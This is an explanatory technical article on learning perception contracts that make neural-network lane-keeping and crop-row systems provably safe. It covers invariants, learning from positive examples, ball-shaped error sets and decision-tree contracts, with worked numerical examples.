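# Learning specifications for neural perception from correct examples and safety invariants

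## Why a perception network has no specification, and how one can be learned

A specification for neural perception is a formal statement of how accurately a neural network must read its surroundings for the machine that relies on it to stay safe. Cars, aircraft and farm robots use such networks to turn camera images into a few numbers, such as the distance from the centre of a lane, which ordinary control software then acts on. Engineers can write down what the control software should do and, for many designs, prove that it does it. This is harder for the network because nobody can state mathematically which images correspond to which distance. Researchers have therefore begun to learn the missing specification from data. They collect pairs of values, the true distance and the network's estimate, mostly from simulators, and search for a condition that covers the pairs and provably keeps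 the whole machine safe. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, called such a condition a perception contract and developed its general theory.

### The closed loop

A car that uses one camera to keep to its lane is a simple vision-based autonomous system. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), divides such systems into four components. The sensor, here the camera, produces an image of the road. The perception module, which is the neural network and the processing around it, turns the image into an estimate of a few physical quantities, such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between the car and the road. The processing may be conventional. For example, once a network has marked certain pixels as lane paint, a geometric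 routine can complete the broken lines and compute the middle between them. The controller converts the estimate into a steering command. The dynamics, meaning the way the physical car responds to commands, determine its new position, from which the camera takes the next image. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the next image.

One round of the loop looks like this:

- image = camera(s, w)
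- estimate = perception(image)
- command = controller(estimate)
- next s = dynamics(s, command)

Here s is the ground truth, the actual value of the quantity that the perception module estimates. The environment parameters, w, are conditions such as light, fog or road type that change the image without changing s. The controller never receives s, so if the perception module estimates that a centred car is 0.3 m to the left, the controller will correct an offset that does not exist.

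Safety requirements, however, concern only s. A lane-keeping requirement limits the true distance from the centre. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an emergency brake that must always keep the distance to an obstacle above a minimum. Neither requirement refers to images, so an engineer cannot directly derive from it what the network should output.

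### Images without a definition

For most software, a specification relates inputs to outputs. For example, a sorting routine must return the numbers it received in ascending order. Similarly, the perception module would have to return 0.4 whenever the image shows a car 0.4 m left of centre. The difficulty is defining "shows a car 0.4 m left of centre" precisely. That would require a formula over pixel values that holds for all images taken from that position and for no others, in sun and in rain, on fresh paint and on worn paint, with a lorry hiding half of the line. Engineers use a neural network because they have no such formula. Seshia raises the same difficulty when he asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?", and Mitra and colleagues consider it unrealistic to define lane markings through the colour density of pixels.

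For small artificial scenes, the formula does exist. Mitra and colleagues describe work that represents the surroundings as a list of triangles and the camera as an ideal pinhole, so the image from any position can be calculated. The verifier then divides the possible camera positions into regions within which the camera records identical images. This took about an hour for the largest road scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges, and a later version that handles whole sets of images at once scales substantially better. But nobody has a list of triangles that represents a public road in changing weather, and a guarantee for an artificial scene would not automatically apply to a real road.

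Much of the literature on verifying neural networks studies a different property, local robustness. A network is robust around a training image x if every image that differs from x by at most δ, according to some measure of pixel difference, receives an output within ε of the output for x. Tools can prove this for individual networks, and regular competitions compare the tools. A robustness proof rules out adversarial examples around x, in which a barely visible change to the pixels flips the output, but it does not establish that the network's estimate of the car's position is correct. A network that returned 0.4 m for every image would be robust around all of them, and the controller would steer right until the car had left the lane.

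Seshia raises further doubts about robustness proofs. The perturbations they cover may never occur on a road. Large changes in the pixels may also leave the scene equivalent. When the sun goes behind a cloud, nearly every pixel changes by far more than any small δ, but the car is still 0.4 m left of centre. A proof about the network alone also doesn't show how an error affects the car. In an emergency-braking system that Seshia studied with Dreossi and Donzé in 2017, an image classifier made several mistakes, one of which was harmless and another a real hazard. Seshia advises starting with a specification of the whole system, which engineers can write, and working back to the network. Perception contracts are one way to do that.

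### From a safe system to a contract

The work begins with an imaginary car whose controller receives the ground truth, with no neural network involved. Control theory has well-established methods for proving such a car safe. A common one uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies safety. For example, if the car starts within a metre of the centre, and no step from within a metre can take it outside, then it always stays within a metre. This can be proved without checking each possible journey.

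When the controller acts on a wrong estimate, the step sometimes still preserves the invariant. A pair of ground truth and estimate is a positive example if acting on the estimate preserves the invariant. Astorga and colleagues judge perception errors only by this effect, regardless of their size in metres. A car in the middle of the lane and parallel to the road therefore has more room for error than a car at the edge or at an angle.

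The pair lists only what the perception module estimates, but other things, such as speed or a wet surface, also influence the step. Astorga and colleagues let a contract include a pair only if the step preserves the invariant in every situation that the invariant permits with that ground truth.

A perception contract is a formal condition on the ground truth and the network's estimate that, when met, guarantees the invariant. The simplest contract is a bound on the error. An article in Nautilus compares this to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, so a driver who keeps the needle 5 below the limit will not speed. Mitra and colleagues note that a single bound works in fairly stationary surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary. A contract can instead allow different amounts of error in different places, and it can be a logical formula, a decision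 tree or a small neural network.

Whether a contract makes a real car safe depends on correctness and conformance. A contract is correct if every estimate it allows keeps the system safe. Conformance is the extent to which the real perception module's estimates satisfy the contract. Astorga and colleagues prove that the system is safe if an invariant establishes safety under perfect perception, the contract is correct with respect to that invariant, and the perception module conforms in every situation the system can reach. The proof is by induction over steps. If the invariant holds at one step and the estimate satisfies the contract, then the invariant holds after the next step.

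Correctness is established by proof. The statement to check involves only a few real numbers (the ground truth, the estimate, the command and the next position) and no image, so for suitable formulas a constraint solver can search all their values at once. The proof assumes that the model of the dynamics can reproduce every movement of the real car. Engineers try to meet this requirement by making the model permissive. For instance, a model might allow any skid up to some limit without representing the water on the road, in which case the proof doesn't cover skids beyond that limit.

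A contract does not relate a network's inputs to its outputs, because the ground truth is not one of those inputs. Mitra and colleagues point out that tools for verifying neural networks therefore cannot check whether a network conforms to its contract, so conformance has to be tested on samples. In a simulator the ground truth is available for every image, but on a real road it takes extra position sensors. Samples can support a statistical claim about conditions like those sampled, so Mitra and colleagues limit the assurance to a narrow operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system should work and for which its makers claim safety.

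With a contract, an engineer still has to rely on an unproven assumption about the network, but a weaker one than that it is right about every image. The engineer only has to assume that its estimates stay within a set of harmless errors, and can use ground truth to test whether any given estimate is within that set.

### Correct examples only

Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write useful contracts by hand, because a network's errors differ from region to region in ways that nobody can work out by looking at thousands of images. They place their alternative in the software engineering tradition of specification mining, in which a tool records how an ordinary program behaves and generalises from the recorded runs. In 2002, Ammons, Bodík and Larus learned automata that describe valid sequences of method calls. Daikon, a tool that Ernst and colleagues presented in 1999, records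 the values of variables whenever a method begins and ends, and proposes conditions that held in all the runs as likely invariants. Seshia also recommends specification mining as the way to get from data to a formal specification. A verifier can try to prove a likely invariant of an ordinary program from its code, but it can't prove a conjecture about a perception network from the network alone, because the network doesn't contain the ground truth.

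Mining also has a weakness that learning theory has studied since 1967. Recorded runs show what happens but include no examples of what must not happen. E. Mark Gold, prompted partly by the question of how children acquire language, modeled learning from such examples. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the work that followed. In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings. The learner is an algorithm that receives strings from an unknown language one at a time and outputs a hypothesis after each. The strings can come in any order, but every string in the language must eventually appear. The learner succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct hypothesis and never changes it.

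Gold proved that no learner succeeds on a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. In outline, suppose a learner sees one string of the infinite language over and over. That string might be the whole language, so a successful learner must eventually output the set containing only that string. Once it does, it sees a second string, then a third after it outputs the set of two, and so on. The complete sequence lists the infinite language, and the learner changes its hypothesis infinitely often.

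Correct examples can refute a guess that is too narrow, but not one that is too broad. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates this with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. If the learner wrongly guesses "even length", the first string of odd length will refute it. If it wrongly guesses "all strings", no example will refute it, because every string of even length fits that guess too. Lange and colleagues write that an overgeneralised hypothesis "cannot be detected from text", where "text" is the technical term for a stream of correct examples.

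In 1980 Dana Angluin characterized the classes of languages that avoid this difficulty. Each language in the class needs a telltale, a finite set of its strings that no smaller language in the class contains in full, and an algorithm must be able to list the telltales. Once a language's telltale has appeared in the examples, the hypothesis that this is the correct language can't be too broad. If the hypotheses for a perception network have the form "the error is never larger than r", the telltale for each bound is an example with an error of exactly r, since any smaller bound would exclude it. Data alone can therefore rule out every smaller bound only if they contain an error of that size, and the network's worst errors may well be rare. A cautious learner can choose the narrowest hypothesis that fits the data, which linguists call the subset principle, but the next larger error will refute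 that hypothesis.

Theorists have looked for ways around these results. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) examines whether a somewhat weaker notion of success is attainable. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) mentions several variants, including a learner that may output a short list of candidates. In another variant, the learner also receives traces of the machine that accepts the strings, which makes languages identifiable across the whole Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of grammar types. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) considered algorithms that must generate only valid strings and also cover all the unseen ones. This is impossible for most collections of languages from correct examples alone, but it becomes possible for every countable collection if the learner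 also receives negative examples, meaning invalid strings.

Johnson (2004) describes a similar argument about children. If a child receives no negative information, some other mechanism must keep her from settling on a more expressive language than her own. Researchers dispute what that mechanism might be and what exactly Gold's theorem shows about it. In the perception problem, the mechanism is the invariant. Given one pair of ground truth and estimate, the controller and the model of the dynamics can be used to calculate whether the invariant still holds after the step. Given a whole contract, a solver can search for a counterexample, which is a pair that the contract allows even though acting on the estimate would break the invariant. The counterexample doesn't have to come from an image or a crash, real or simulated, and the network may never produce that estimate. Astorga and colleagues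 built their learning algorithm on the exchange of proposed contracts and counterexamples.

A contract must thus include the pairs in the data and exclude those that the invariant rules out. The task is also less demanding than Gold's, in which the learner had to name one unknown set exactly, because a contract need not describe the network's errors exactly. It has to contain every pair that the network produces and only pairs that the system can tolerate, and many different contracts may meet both requirements.

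### A car in one dimension

A car whose state is a single number is enough to show how much estimation error the invariant allows. Let d be the car's offset from the centre in metres, with left as positive, and let e be the estimate of d. In each step the controller steers back by half of the estimate, so the new offset is d − 0.5e. The invariant is |d| ≤ 1. Under perfect perception e equals d, so every step halves the offset and the invariant holds.

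Under imperfect perception, a step preserves the invariant if d − 0.5e is between −1 and 1, so the estimate e can range from 2d − 2 to 2d + 2. The tolerable error, e − d, therefore ranges from d − 2 to d + 2.

| True offset d | Tolerable estimates e | Tolerable errors e − d |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 to 0 | −3 to 1 |
| 0 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 0.5 | −1 to 3 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | −1 to 3 |

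At the left edge, d = 1, the car stays within the edges even if the estimate is 3 m too far to the left, because the controller steers back hard and the car ends up exactly at the opposite edge. An estimate more than 1 m too far to the right is unsafe, because it places the car to the right of the centre and the controller then steers it left, past the edge.

The simplest contract requires |e − d| ≤ r at every position. The new offset equals 0.5d − 0.5(e − d), so its size is at most 0.5 + 0.5r. This is at most 1 when r ≤ 1, so a bound of 1 preserves the invariant. With a bound of 1.2, the invariant can fail, because when d = 1 the contract allows e = −0.2, an error of size 1.2, and the car moves to 1.1.

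Hidden quantities such as speed change the set of tolerable pairs. Suppose that at high speed the same command moves the car by 0.8e instead of 0.5e. The pair d = 0.9, e = −0.15 then leaves the car inside the lane at low speed, at 0.975, but outside it at high speed, at 1.02. A contract meant for both speeds must therefore exclude this pair. The bound of 1 already does, and it is correct for any factor between 0 and 1.

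The choice of invariant matters just as much. An invariant might require that no step take the car further from the centre, that is, |d − 0.5e| ≤ |d|. At d = 0.1, only estimates from 0 to 0.4 would then pass, and at d = 0, only the exact value would. Astorga and colleagues had this problem with their lane-keeping vehicle, where a tiny error near the centre line could put the vehicle on the other side, so they relaxed the invariant close to the line.

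Suppose a simulator yields five pairs (d, e): (0.4, 0.5), (−0.3, −0.25), (0.9, 0.75), (0, 0.1) and (−0.8, −0.95). No error is larger than 0.15, so error bounds of 0.2, 1 and 1.2 all fit the data. The invariant rules out 1.2, which more examples with small errors could never do. The bounds 0.2 and 1 are consistent with both the data and the invariant, so we can't choose between them on that basis.

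The smallest admissible contract contains only the five pairs. It is correct because each pair is a positive example, but it is useless because a sixth image will almost certainly produce a pair outside it. The largest admissible contract contains all tolerable pairs, here every d and e with |d| ≤ 1 and |d − 0.5e| ≤ 1. Any contract between these two is also admissible, because removing pairs from a correct contract cannot make it incorrect. On a plot of e against d, the largest contract covers an area of 8, the bound of 1 covers 4, and the bound of 0.2 covers 0.8. A bound that widens towards the centre, |e − d| ≤ 2 − |d|, is also correct and covers 6.

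A tight contract supports a stronger conclusion. If errors are at most r, the car drifts towards the region within r of the centre. A bound of 0.2 therefore implies that the car settles to within about 0.2 m of the centre, whereas a bound of 1 implies only that it stays in the lane. But a network violates a tight contract more easily. If glare at d = 0.9 leads to an estimate of 0.4, the error of 0.5 m breaks the bound of 0.2, even though the car moves safely to 0.7.

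The largest contract gives the network the best chance to conform, but Astorga and colleagues explain why using it is seldom practical. For a realistic vehicle, it depends on every situation the invariant permits and on nonlinear dynamics, and a logic simple enough for a solver may be unable to express it. It is also the same for every network, so it doesn't describe the errors of the particular network in the car. A loose contract can even accept a network that ignores its input. For example, a network that returned 0 for every image would satisfy the bound of 1 at every position in the lane, since its error is never larger than the offset. The controller would never steer, and because this road has no bends or wind, the car would stay at its starting offset. If the model of the dynamics included a slight bend, the proof would fail because a car at the edge that does not steer would leave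 the lane. The bound would have to be smaller to allow for the bend.

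## Lane keeping in 2022: error sets fitted to simulated images

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues used a compromise between a single error bound and the largest correct contract. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into small cells and gave each cell a ball of permitted estimates. They set the ball's position from simulated images and its size from the invariant. They called the collection of balls an approximate abstraction of perception because it replaces the camera and the network in a proof. It is effectively a perception contract, and Li, Ji and colleagues described it as one in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025).

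### The simulated car

The car, a small electric Polaris GEM e2, drives at 2.8 m/s along a straight road in the Gazebo simulator, in a lane 4 m wide. The perception module uses LaneNet, a published neural network that marks the lane-line pixels in a 512 × 256 colour image. Conventional routines then fit a curve to each line and convert the result to a view from above. They output the distance d between the car and the lane centre, and the angle ψ between the car and the road. Both are positive when the car has to steer left to correct them, so d has the opposite sign from the offset of the one-dimensional car.

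The controller is the Stanley controller, a standard steering rule:

u = ψ + arctan(K·d / v)

Here u is the steering angle, v is the speed and K = 0.45 is a constant that sets how strongly the car reacts. The first term turns the front wheels parallel to the road. The second turns them further towards the lane centre, by an angle that grows with the distance and shrinks with the speed. The controller never steers more than 0.61 radians (35°) to either side.

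For the dynamics, Hsieh and colleagues used the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel and leaves out skidding. The state consists of the position x along the road, the position y to the left of the centre and the heading θ. With a wheelbase L of 1.75 m and steps Δt of 0.1 s, one step is:

- next x = x + v·cos(θ + u)·Δt
- next y = y + v·sin(θ + u)·Δt
- next θ = θ + (v/L)·sin(u)·Δt

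On this road the ground truth is d = −y and ψ = −θ. If the car is 1 m to the right of the centre and parallel to the road, a correct estimate makes it steer about 9° to the left and come 4.4 cm closer to the centre in one step. If the perception module instead estimated that it was 1 m to the left of the centre, the car would steer to the right and move 4.4 cm further from the centre.

The car starts within 1.2 m of the centre and within 15° of the road's direction, and it must never be more than 2 m from the centre. To prove this for perfect perception, Hsieh and colleagues used the Lyapunov function V = √(d² + ψ²), which measures the distance from the desired state, with d in metres and ψ in radians. The invariant requires that V, computed from the true values, never increase from one step to the next.

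### Centre from the data, radius from the invariant

Take the cell that contains all cars between 0.9 and 1.2 m left of the centre that point between 12° and 15° to the left. The simulator renders images from random states in this cell, and LaneNet processes them. Each image yields a pair consisting of the ground truth z* = (d*, ψ*) and the estimate z = (d, ψ). Linear regression then finds the matrix A and the vector b for which A·z* + b comes closest to the estimates on average. If the network tends to place the car 10 cm too far to the right, this centre shifts by 10 cm too. The contract for the cell permits every estimate z with

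‖z − (A·z* + b)‖ ≤ r

where the bars denote ordinary distance in the plane of d and ψ.

The radius r is found by constrained optimisation. A solver searches all states in the cell and all conceivable estimates for the smallest distance between the centre and an estimate that would break the invariant if acted on, and r is set just below that distance. Solvers of this kind also report how far the true minimum might lie below the value they found. Hsieh and colleagues subtract that amount so that numerical inaccuracy can't make the ball too large. If the solver proves that no estimate would break the invariant for any state in the cell, the radius is infinite.

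The calculation can be done by hand for the one-dimensional car, whose tolerable estimates at offset d range from 2d − 2 to 2d + 2. Suppose the regression gives a centre of 0.9d between d = 0.5 and d = 1. The nearest harmful estimates lie just below 2d − 2, which is 2 − 1.1d from the centre. This distance falls to 0.9 at d = 1, so the radius for the whole cell is just under 0.9. Dividing the cell at d = 0.75 leaves the outer half with the same radius but increases the inner half's to almost 1.18, because the inner half excludes the worst state, d = 1.

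The contract is correct by construction. No ball contains a harmful estimate for any state in its cell, so the next step preserves the invariant whichever value from the ball the controller receives. This holds regardless of the quality of the data. Unrepresentative images would misplace the ball, so fewer of the network's estimates would fall inside it.

The choice of V limits the argument. A car can reduce V by approaching the centre even as it turns further from the road's direction, so the invariant alone does not keep the heading within 15°. Because the grid has no cells beyond 15°, the proof covers the car only while it stays on the grid.

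Hsieh and colleagues also checked the controller's code, since a program can differ from the formula it implements. For example, the Stanley formula divides by the speed, while the C program uses the library function atan2 to avoid dividing by zero. They wrote the contract as a C function that returns an arbitrary value from the permitted ball, and joined it to the C code for the controller and the bicycle model. CBMC, a program checker that searches all possible inputs for a violation of a stated condition, then confirmed that the invariant holds.

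### How many estimates the balls cover

Whether LaneNet conforms to the contract is an empirical matter. Hsieh and colleagues measured coverage, the share of LaneNet's estimates that fall inside the ball, on at least 300 test images per cell. The images showed roads with two, four or six lanes, by day or at dawn, and every combination of state and conditions was equally likely. They compared three grids, all with cells 0.3 m wide:

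| Grid (positions × headings) | Range of headings per cell | Computing time, three road types | Computing time, one road type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 6° | 271 s | 364 s |
| 8 × 10 | 3° | 617 s | 765 s |
| 8 × 20 | 1.5° | 1,097 s | 1,351 s |

The optimisation uses only the pairs that LaneNet produced, not the network itself, so each cell took between 7 and 10 seconds even though LaneNet is far larger than the networks that verification tools usually handle.

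Finer grids gave higher coverage, partly because of the worst state's effect on the radius and partly because a straight-line fit follows the network's errors more closely over a small range. In the finest grid, several cells exceeded 90%. Coverage also rose when the test images showed only the two-lane road, because the estimates scattered less and more of them fit into a ball of the same size. An engineer can therefore increase coverage by narrowing the operational design domain.

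Each additional quantity that the perception module estimates multiplies the number of grid cells, so finer grids require much more computation when there are more than two quantities. As an alternative, Hsieh and colleagues divided the plane into four quadrants and eight levels of V. The number of levels doesn't depend on the number of quantities, and coverage followed much the same pattern.

An estimate outside the ball can be harmless. In the one-dimensional example, the ball at d = 1 runs from 0 to 1.8, but every estimate up to 4 keeps the car in the lane. The ball has to stop at the nearest harmful estimate, which is on the low side here, so it excludes many harmless estimates on the high side. Low coverage can therefore reflect the shape of the contract as well as the quality of the network. Astorga and colleagues later replaced the balls with more flexible decision trees.

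A share measured on 300 images also differs from the share that an unlimited number of images would give. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. Let p be the true coverage of a cell under the sampling scheme, p̂ the coverage measured on N independent images, and β the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

For 90% confidence, β is 0.1, and ln(10) is about 2.303. With N = 300, the margin is √(2.303/600) ≈ 0.062. If a cell's measured coverage is 90%, its true coverage is therefore at least 83.8%, with 90% confidence. To guarantee 90% true coverage at the same confidence, the measured coverage must be at least 96.2%.

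The inequality makes no assumption about how the network's errors are distributed, but the confidence applies to each cell separately. Among the 160 cells of the finest grid, as many as 16 could be expected to fall below their bounds. For 90% confidence in all 160 bounds at once, β has to be 0.1/160 for each cell, and the margin grows to 0.111. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, which becomes a serious obstacle when the failures of interest are rare.

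In 50 simulated runs of 3 seconds each, Hsieh and colleagues also replaced LaneNet with a random choice from the ball that the contract permits, using the coarsest grid. On average, the tracking error was close to that of the car with LaneNet, and both differed from the car with perfect perception in similar ways. This suggests that the fitted centres capture LaneNet's typical bias. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a random choice is seldom the worst one and all the runs began between 0.6 and 0.9 m from the lane's centre, away from the region where the contract does badly.

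### The empty region at the lane centre

On all the grids, coverage was lowest for cars that were nearly centred in the lane and nearly parallel to the road, which are the safest states. This is because V must never increase, which leaves no room for error at the target itself, as with the one-dimensional car. If the perception module places a centred and parallel car 5 cm from the centre, the controller steers by less than half a degree and the car ends up about 2 mm off the centre line. A passenger wouldn't notice this deviation, but it increases V and so breaks the invariant.

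The optimisation therefore fails in one of two ways in the cells around the centre. If the regression has found a bias, the centre of the ball may be a harmful estimate, in which case the ball is empty and the coverage is zero by definition. If there is hardly any bias, the ball exists, but its radius is close to zero and almost no real estimates fall inside it. Hsieh and colleagues relate this to a known result in control theory that feedback with a fixed resolution can bring a system near its target but not exactly to it.

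Other choices of V support this explanation. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, compared three on the same network. When V was the distance |d| alone, coverage collapsed in a band along d = 0, at every heading. When V was the size of the steering command, |ψ + arctan(K·d/v)|, the band ran diagonally through the states in which the two terms cancel. With √(d² + ψ²), the low-coverage region shrank to a spot around the origin. The region moved with the points where V is zero, although LaneNet had not changed. The diagonal band also appeared for a robot that drives between crop rows using a different network.

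Hsieh and colleagues consider the gap tolerable in practice because a centred and aligned car is in no danger. That is reasonable as a description of the car, but it leaves the proof incomplete. The induction needs the estimate to fall inside the ball at every step, and a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time in the cells where the estimate almost never does.

To fix this, they weaken the invariant so that V may rise and fall as long as it never exceeds a fixed barrier ρ. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, derives the possible values of ρ. The barrier must enclose every starting state, and the largest V among these is √(1.2² + (π/12)²) ≈ 1.23, for a car 1.2 m from the centre at an angle of 15°. It must also exclude every unsafe state, all of which have a V above 2.0. Any ρ of at least 1.23 and below 2.0 works, and Hsieh and colleagues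 chose 1.27. They still had to show that V does not increase under perfect perception, because a car with correct estimates stays behind the barrier only if this holds.

With the barrier at 1.27, the gap at the lane centre disappeared. This follows from the bicycle model, in which the car travels 0.28 m per step and turns by at most 0.09 radians, so V can grow by at most about 0.3 per step. Wherever V is below 0.97, no estimate can take the car past the barrier in one step. The solver therefore finds no harmful estimate in a cell at the lane centre, and the ball is unlimited. Any network would achieve full coverage there, so LaneNet's result is not evidence of its accuracy.

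The relaxed contract sets requirements only for the outer states, and coverage remained low at two corners of the grid, where the car is far to one side and points further outwards. A car that is 1.2 m to the right and points 15° to the right would cross the barrier in one step if it drove straight on. These corners are among the permitted starting states, so the remaining gap is more serious than the one the barrier closed.

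### From coverage to safety on the road

Hsieh and colleagues explicitly decline to treat coverage as the probability that the whole system is safe. Coverage depends on how often each situation occurs in the test images, and they don't know how their uniform sample relates to the states and conditions a real car encounters. For example, half of their images show dawn and none show rain. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't solve this problem, because it only relates a sample to the distribution it was drawn from.

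Their introduction is less cautious, calling the system safe in the cells with high coverage on the grounds that the contract probably contains all of the network's estimates there. A coverage of 90% does not support this, since one test estimate in ten lay outside the ball. Even at 95%, a car that acts on ten estimates per second would receive one from outside the ball every two seconds on average. Most of these might be harmless, but the proof does not cover them. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the gap between sample and deployment by treating the environment as an unknown probability distribution and adding a separate step in which engineers validate the guarantee on data from an offline deployment setting.

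In *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022), Hsieh, Koh and colleagues extended the approach to drones that estimate their relative positions from pairs of camera images. They fitted error bounds that widen with distance and cover 99% or 90% of 10,000 simulated samples. The bounds widened steeply as they added fog to the simulation, until the proof that the drones keep a safe distance no longer applied.

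## Lane keeping and crop rows in 2023: contracts learned as decision trees

The balls used in 2022 exclude many harmless estimates. Hsieh suggested decision trees as one way to get more flexible shapes. Astorga and colleagues then built Perceptor, a tool that learns contracts as decision trees, and applied it to the lane-keeping car and to a small robot that drives between rows of corn. Perceptor must find a contract that contains every positive example in the data, while a ball may leave some out.

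### The synthesis problem and the safety theorem

Perceptor takes as input a controller, a model of the environment, an invariant that holds under perfect perception, and a finite set of images with known ground truth. Running the perception module on these images gives pairs of ground truth and estimate, which serve as the positive examples. The user also chooses a logic, which determines the kinds of formula a contract may use. The synthesis problem is to find a formula in this logic that every positive example satisfies and that allows no pair that could break the invariant.

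The safety theorem for perception contracts then applies to this formula. Besides an invariant that ensures safety under perfect perception and a perception module that conforms to a correct contract, the theorem requires that the model of the environment, which includes the car's own mechanics, simulates the real environment. Simulating it means that real states can be matched with model states so that matched states have the same ground truth and every real starting state has a match. Whenever the real environment responds to a command, the model must also be able to respond in a way that leads to a matching state. In some of the experiments, for example, the model allows any speed between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, so it can match a car whose speed varies within that range.

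### How the learner and the solver take turns

Perceptor uses counterexample-guided synthesis, in which one program proposes a solution and another tries to refute it. Garg, Neider and colleagues had already used this method with decision trees in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, to find invariants of ordinary programs, with a program verifier supplying the counterexamples. Their learner also had to handle implications of the form "if the invariant contains this state, it must contain that one too". Perceptor already has the invariant, so it can label every pair as positive or negative and does not need implications.

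The loop has four steps:

1. The learner receives the labelled pairs and calculates a list of features for each.
2. It builds a decision tree that classifies every pair correctly and proposes the tree as a contract.
3. Gurobi, an optimisation solver, searches for a pair that the tree allows but that breaks the invariant.
4. If Gurobi finds such a counterexample, Perceptor labels it negative, adds it to the data and returns to the first step. Otherwise, the tree is the contract.

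Most of the features are octagonal expressions. For two quantities a and b, these are a, b, a + b, a − b and their negatives. They are called octagonal because upper limits on them enclose a shape with at most eight sides. Each test in the tree compares one feature with a constant, so the contract consists of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". This keeps the problem manageable for the solver, although the controller and the dynamics still contain sines and arctangents.

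Astorga and colleagues tried two sets of base features. The first contains only the errors in distance and heading, so the contract limits errors in the same way throughout a region. The second contains the true and estimated values of both distance and heading, so the permitted error can change with the car's position.

The learner adapts Quinlan's ID3 algorithm, which builds a tree from the top down, choosing at each point the test that best separates positive from negative examples. Perceptor keeps splitting until every branch contains only one kind of example, because a contract has to include every positive example and exclude every known counterexample. Many other tree learners stop once a branch contains mostly one kind, because real data contain noise.

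The solver then checks whether the following formula holds for all values of its variables. It is given here without a marker for whose turn it is to move:

C(g, e) ∧ Inv(g, u, h, m) ∧ T(m, e, m′, u′) ⇒ Inv(g, u′, h, m′)

C is the proposed contract, g the ground truth and e the estimate. h contains hidden quantities such as speed, m is the controller's memory, and u is its previous command. T holds if a controller with memory m receives e, changes its memory to m′ and issues the command u′. The formula therefore requires that whenever the contract allows the estimate and the invariant holds, the invariant still holds after the controller acts on the estimate. The estimate appears only where the controller uses it, and the invariant always refers to the ground truth. For the car, the invariant compares the position before and after the command takes effect, so it also depends on the car's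 dynamics.

A counterexample makes the left side true and the right side false. Perceptor keeps only the counterexample's values of g and e, so the contract must exclude any pair that is harmful at even one possible speed.

The one-dimensional car can serve to trace the loop by hand. Its invariant is |d| ≤ 1, its next offset is d − 0.5e, and the errors e − d in its five positive examples range from −0.15 to 0.1. Suppose the learner uses only the error as a feature and places each limit halfway between the nearest positive and negative examples. One possible run is:

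| Round | Errors e − d that the proposal allows | Counterexample (d, e) | Next offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | (1, −1) | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1.075 and above | (−1, 3) | −2.5 |
| 3 | −1.075 to 2.05 | (1, −0.05) | 1.025 |
| 4 | −0.6 to 2.05 | (−1, 0.5) | −1.25 |
| 5 | −0.6 to 0.8 | none | |

The first round has no negative examples, so the learner proposes a contract that allows everything. Correct examples alone could never refute this overgeneralisation, but the counterexamples then narrow it. The final contract allows errors several times larger than any in the data, which is safe because the solver has shown that these errors cannot violate the safety invariant. Different counterexamples would have led to a different contract.

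The loop may never end. If a positive example lies at the edge of what the invariant tolerates, the solver can keep finding harmful pairs closer and closer to it.

Numerical inaccuracy causes a more serious problem. Gurobi approximates the trigonometric functions and rounds its results, so some of its counterexamples are spurious, meaning that the contract already excludes them. Perceptor checks each one with a second solver, Z3. If Gurobi returns only spurious counterexamples, Perceptor accepts the contract. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the contract correct and suggest more powerful verification techniques as future work. They don't report how many contracts Perceptor accepted this way. The 2022 method handled solver error more safely, by reducing each radius by the largest error the solver could make. The problem looks fixable, though, because a finished contract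 involves only a few real numbers and another tool could check it once.

### Reading a learned contract

Astorga and colleagues print one of the contracts that Perceptor learned for the car. It applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and points between 0.10 and 0.16 radians (about 6° to 9°) to the right, towards the centre:

- If y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ must be at least 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ must be below 0.415.
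- Otherwise, θ + ψ must be below 0.132.

Here y and θ are the true position and heading, and d and ψ are the estimates. A perfect perception module would return d = −y and ψ = −θ, so y + d is the error in distance and θ + ψ is the error in heading. The four-term expression adds the two. A positive error of either kind makes the car steer too far to the left, away from the centre.

The contract first tests the size of the combined error in the dangerous direction. If the error is small, the contract only limits the heading error, to 0.132 radians (7.6°). If it is larger, the contract also limits the estimated heading, with a bound that depends on the true position and heading.

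The table applies the contract to a car that is 1.1 m left of the centre and points 0.13 radians to the right. The last column follows from the steering rule and the bicycle model at 2.8 m/s, with steps of 0.05 s:

| Estimate d (m) | Estimate ψ (radians) | Combined error | Contract | Movement in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 0.13 | 0 | allows | 2.4 cm closer to the centre |
| −1.0 | 0.18 | 0.15 | allows | 1.5 cm closer |
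| −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.27 | allows | 2.2 cm closer |
| −0.8 | 0.13 | 0.30 | excludes | 1.8 cm closer |
| −1.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | excludes | 1.3 cm further away |
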